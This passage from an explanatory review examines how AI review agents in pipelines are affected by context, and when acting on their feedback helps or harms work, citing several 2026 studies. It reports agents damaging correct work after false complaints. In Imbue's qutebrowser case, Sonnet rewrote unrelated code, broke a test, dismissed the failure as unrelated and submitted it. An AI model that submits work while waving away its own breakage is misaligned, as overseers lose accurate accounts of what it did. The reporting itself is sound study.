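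Pooling the comments from a review with context and one without raised the success rate to 28.0%. The pooled lists were longer, averaging 7.2 comments instead of 4.1, and false complaints don't lower the success rate.

Other evidence that extra context hurts is weaker than it first appears. In *SWE-PRBench*, Deepak Kumar (2026) gave eight models either a diff with a summary or the same material plus related code. All eight scored lower with the related code, and Kumar concludes that it diluted their attention. However, the largest input was only 500 tokens longer than the smallest and reserved only 40% of its space for the diff, so the added material may have pushed out part of the change under review.

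*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) reports that three snippets retrieved by word matching cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 by 31%. The drop appears to come from mislabelled rows. Each model's recall under that retrieval method differs from its recall in the paper's breakdown by issue type, but exactly matches a different model's recall there. With the rows reassigned, the snippets changed no model's F1 by more than 0.7 points.

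Letting Claude search the repository itself made a much bigger difference. Its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to about 10%, because it made roughly one comment for every eleven patches instead of nearly two per patch. The other four models also lost most of their recall, and their precision rose much less than Claude's. All five ran in Claude Code, which may have favoured Claude.

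### Two companies' accounts

GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes what can go wrong when a reviewer does its own searching. Engineers replaced the reviewer's custom tools with the search and file-reading tools of GitHub's general coding assistant. In internal tests, reviews cost more and produced fewer useful comments. According to the logs, the reviewer searched broadly, guessed at file paths and carried everything it read into later steps.

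GitHub's engineers blamed the instructions that came with the tools, which suited an assistant that has to understand a whole area of code before editing it. They rewrote the instructions so that the reviewer starts from the diff, asks a specific question, such as whether any caller relies on the old behaviour, then searches for possible matches and reads only the lines it needs. In production, this lowered the average cost of a review by about 20% compared with the control. GitHub saw no sign of lower quality but gives no figures for it, and does not claim that narrow reading found more errors than the original tools did.

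Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes giving a reviewer the code changes and review comments from similar past pull requests. In an offline test on 220 cases, history from the same repository raised precision from 5.9% to 8.3% and recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial with customers in March 2026, developers changed their code in response to 41.9% of comments when the reviewer had this history, compared with 31.9% in the control group. Atlassian doesn't say whether similar past pull requests also existed for the control group's changes, so some of the gap may reflect which teams keep such records.

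Atlassian also tried history from other repositories. This extended coverage by 11.3%, but the company dropped it because the gains were not significant and, in two case studies, unfamiliar file names and frameworks either made no difference or made reviews worse. The decision rests mainly on those case studies, since the averages only partly support it. Precision rose by about as much as it had with same-repository history (from 5.6% to 8.0%), although recall barely changed.

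### Reviewing a step with its declared dependencies

A system can make the producer state what each step relies on, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) does this for calculations in theoretical physics. It keeps a ledger in which every assumption, derivation and result is a separate entry that lists the earlier entries it depends on. The main agent has to record how it interprets the problem before it derives anything.

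The main agent calls a verifier for steps it considers pivotal. The verifier receives the step's ledger entry and the full text of its declared dependencies, "and nothing else". It restates the claim, checks whether the dependencies support it, and tries to derive the result another way. When the solution is finished, a second verifier reads the entire ledger and works backwards from the answer, looking for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions. The system withholds the answer until this second verifier accepts it. Morgensztern and colleagues do not measure how many errors either verifier catches.

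### A packet for the heat-pump reviewer

Taken together, these results suggest giving the heat-pump reviewer:

- the report
- the client's brief, word for word
- the passage behind each figure, with its heading, year and units, and access to the whole bulletin
- any assumptions that the researcher or writer recorded, linked to the sentences that depend on them
- an instruction to cite the bulletin or the brief for each complaint, or to state that it found no support.

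The packet leaves out last year's report and general material about the market. The writer's explanation can wait until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

With this packet, the reviewer could catch both errors in the sentence about €310 million. Suppose the writer then finds the bulletin's figure for 2025 sales to homes, €280 million, and corrects the sentence. Every declared dependency now supports it, and the reviewer approves.

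But the researcher had also found the statistics office's lower total and dropped it, assuming without saying so that the association's numbers were more reliable. The corrected sentence depends on that assumption, but no entry records it, so a reviewer limited to declared dependencies never sees the other total. A second reviewer with the full ledger might see it if the software automatically logs every document an agent opens.

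Automatic logging wouldn't help if the assumption left no trace. Suppose the association's sales figures include installation and the client wanted the price of the equipment alone. The researcher used the bulletin's definition of "sales" without noticing that there was a choice, so there is no note, discarded figure or extra document to find. Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, where a verifier can examine an assumption only after an agent has written it down. The heat-pump reviewer would have to think to ask what "sales" includes, without any hint in its packet that the definition matters.

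## What happens when a system acts on a poorly informed review

A reviewer that misses a fault leaves the work unchanged, but a false complaint can make it worse. Suppose the heat-pump report now gives the correct figure for 2025 sales to homes, €280 million, and a reviewer without the bulletin complains that it looks too low. If the pipeline only records the complaint, someone may waste a few minutes checking it. If it instead tells the writer agent to fix the figure, the agent may replace it with a wrong one.

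Whether acting on reviews pays depends partly on how much of the work is faulty to begin with. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write p for the share of tasks that fail without an intervention, r for the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d for the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

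Revision increases the number of sound reports only if p, the share of reports that are faulty, is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of faulty reports that revision fixes and d is the share of sound reports that it spoils. If revision fixes 30% of faulty reports and spoils 10% of sound ones, the break-even point is 25%. If 20 of 100 reports are faulty, revision fixes 6 and spoils 8, so ignoring the reviewer would leave two more sound reports.

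Vasudev and colleagues found that even an accurate critic can do harm. They trained a small model to predict, while an agent was still working, whether it would fail. Given a step from a failing run and a step from a successful one, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that need facts from several sources, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best, while another agent, GLM-4.7, lost 4 percentage points at most. The critic helped a little in a household simulation where the agents nearly always failed without it. Because it interrupted unfinished work, these figures don't apply to a reviewer at the end of a pipeline, but acting on that reviewer's verdicts would also do net harm if it spoiled more good work than it rescued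 bad work.

### Revising after a blind review

Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a producer revises its work using a blind judge's report. Their largest experiment used IFEval, the set of instructions with checkable constraints, and had four steps:

1. One of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-14B, writes a response to an instruction.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the response and lists its faults. The blind judge sees only the response, and the informed judge also sees the instruction.
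3. The model that wrote the response revises it using the list. It still has the instruction. If the judge found no faults, the response stays as it is.
4. A program checks which constraints the response now meets.

For comparison, they also asked the model to revise without a report, and to revise using a perfect list of broken constraints from the checking program. They then ran similar experiments on question answering and arithmetic, with Llama as the reviser.

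| Feedback | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the blind judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. The 1,080 responses had 1,664 constraints in total. When the models revised using the blind judge's reports, they fixed 90 broken constraints but broke 331 that they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56.

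False complaints caused much of this damage directly. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 constraints as broken. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else. The judge also listed 12 or more faults in 397 of the responses, which gave the models a lot to edit.

On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each new round of blind review, from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%. The informed judge's feedback raised the share by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

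But the informed judge was not clearly better than a plain instruction to revise. It scored 1.3 points higher on the full set and did slightly worse in the first round on the smaller subset. The perfect list did best partly because the models using it left most responses alone. They revised only 236, and broke 13 constraints in those revisions.

### Question answering and arithmetic

On question answering, where the blind judge still saw the question, accuracy fell by 3.7 points after the judge's feedback and by 3.0 points when the model was just told to revise. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 3.7-point drop came from the feedback rather than from revising at all.

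In arithmetic, revising without a report was by far the worst option, spoiling 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a response by rereading the instruction, but has nothing else to check a finished calculation against, so it changes right answers. Another likely reason is that the model had to write a new version every time in this control, whereas a solution was left alone if a judge found no fault. The blind judge's feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, which could be chance. Even the informed judge's complaints led Llama to spoil 29 solutions and fix only 23.

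### How far the harm extends

Most deployed reviewers at least see the user's request, so Kumar and colleagues added a version of the instruction-following test in which the judge saw the request without its constraints, as if those were in a system prompt. They had a model rewrite each request to remove every requirement, such as those on format, length and keywords.

When the judge knew the general request, its feedback lowered the share of constraints met by 8.0 points, with the models fixing 28 constraints and breaking 66. Two repeats gave almost the same result. The drop was about a third smaller than the 12.0 points when the judge saw the response alone, but a plain instruction to revise raised the share by 5.9 points.

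Blind feedback from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also lowered the scores, by 9.2 points on instruction following, 7.3 on question answering and 3.7 on arithmetic. Its informed feedback raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points respectively, so the benefit of an informed review depends heavily on the judge.

Kumar and colleagues also tried having the producer act only on the blind judge's most serious complaint, which reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the judge a random 63% of the constraints worked better. Its feedback then produced a gain of 4.2 points, close to the 4.8-point gain when it saw all of them.

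The revising models were small, and stronger ones might ignore more of the false complaints. But current models also damage correct work at times. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs against written requirements, explain any fault and propose a fix. When they wrongly rejected a correct program, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. Excluding the programs that turned out to have real defects, the figure was 28.9%.

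Acting on these reviews would still have been worthwhile. When the reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. At Farrag's corrected rates, applying every fix to 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would repair about 9 and break 1 or 2 working ones. By the formula above, applying every fix repairs more programs than it breaks when more than about 2% are buggy. This is a favourable case, because the reviewers had the requirements and the programs were short and self-contained.

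Asking for an explanation and a fix also made the reviewers reject more correct programs. Their false rejection rate rose from 10.6% to 16.0% on the original labels, and from 3.7% to 5.9% on the labels Farrag corrected.

### One-line verdicts on BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta's feedback on BOBA-Bench was much shorter. The message that raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59% told the agent only that the code did not satisfy the specification. This was true every time the agent received the message. The agent then had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request.

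The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models. However, the share of chains in which at least one change broke a passing test also rose by 3 to 9 points. For six of the models, this rise could be due to chance. The agent making the repair had no memory of writing the code, so it had to figure out how the code worked before changing it.

When the feedback also named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round, compared with 16.8% without the names. But it broke a passing test in 12.0% of the rounds with names, compared with 7.2% of the rounds without them.

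Cuadron and Gupta then made the checker unreliable by having it reject correct submissions at random. In this version, the agent received the message in the same conversation where it had written the code. The table shows the share of 100 chains in which every request passed its tests.

| Agent | No checker | Checker always right | One correct submission in ten rejected | Half of correct submissions rejected |
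|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the score by at most 2 points. After a false alarm, the agents nearly always changed their code instead of recognising the mistake and resubmitting it unchanged, but the new version still passed the tests about 98% of the time.

False alarms did more damage in new conversations. When the checker rejected one in ten correct submissions, the five models with results broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of unnecessary repairs, compared with an average of less than 2% for the two agents that continued the same conversation. The effect on completed chains was small enough that it could be due to chance. But when the checker rejected half of the correct submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, compared with 76% with a reliable checker and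 69% with no checker.

### Why detailed complaints may do more harm

Bare false alarms may have done so little harm because they don't specify what to change. An agent told only that its code is wrong has to compare it with the specification, and if it finds no mistake it may make a harmless edit. But if the reviewer complains that a response should be in capital letters, the agent can simply comply, even though the instruction asked for lower case.

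Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) offers some evidence that more detailed review comments lead to bigger code changes. The company had one agent fix issues in open-source projects, a second review the fix, and a third address the review. The third agent received either the full comments, with more than 6,000 characters of analysis, or a summary of fewer than 1,000 characters. Across 64 trials, Claude Sonnet changed 46 lines on average with the full comments and 19 with the summary. Claude Opus, a stronger model, changed 11 with the full comments and 9 with the summary.

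In one case, the reviewer found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code in a change to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. When Sonnet saw a summary of the reviewer's comments, it changed four lines, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. When it saw the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests.

These complaints were genuine, so the comparison doesn't show what detailed false complaints do. The explanation for the difference between Kumar's results and BOBA-Bench's is therefore an inference, and others are plausible. The agents on BOBA-Bench were far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B and could run their code. They also received only one message, whereas Kumar's blind judge often listed a dozen faults.

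A message without details can also do damage. In Kumar's arithmetic test, a bare instruction to revise did more damage than the blind judge's detailed complaints. Farrag also cites a study of six kinds of task in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty.

Sometimes the damage has little to do with the reviewer's request. Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours, and Imbue's reviewer asked only for more tests. Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure, decided it was unrelated and submitted the code. Imbue found that when Sonnet's instructions let it skip any issue it was not confident about fixing, it made smaller changes and no longer caused severe failures.

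### When a system stores a faulty review

A review that nobody acts on immediately can still affect later work if the system keeps it. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. A prover agent wrote attempts, and any attempt presented as a solution needed approval from three models. The system saved the attempts and reviews, extracted lemmas (smaller results that may help with a proof) from both, and stored the lemmas in a library for later attempts.

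Twelve attempts reached the verifiers over three runs. In ten of them, the Claude verifier returned an error or output that the software could not read, and the system recorded this as a rejection, so even a correct proof could not have passed. The runs finished normally, and the stored verdicts looked the same as real rejections.

The strict rule did have some value. The Gemini verifier approved three claimed solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution all three times.

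The library also stored parts of the reviews without their context. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. In one of these, a reviewer corrected an attempt by showing that its own equation gave 4/9 instead of 5/8. The library stored the correction as a standalone result, with no note that the equation came from a failed argument. A later prover could mistake it for a fact about the original problem.

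The agent that searched the library passed these lemmas on to later attempts, citing at least one of them in 174 of its 1,469 answers (11.8%). Nearly all of those answers went to a run in which no attempt had reached the verifiers, so the lemmas came from reviews of another prover's work. Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the lemmas did harm, since some were true but useless, and nobody compared attempts with and without them. They suggest recording a verifier's failure to answer separately from a rejection, and labelling each lemma taken from a review with the argument it was meant to refute.
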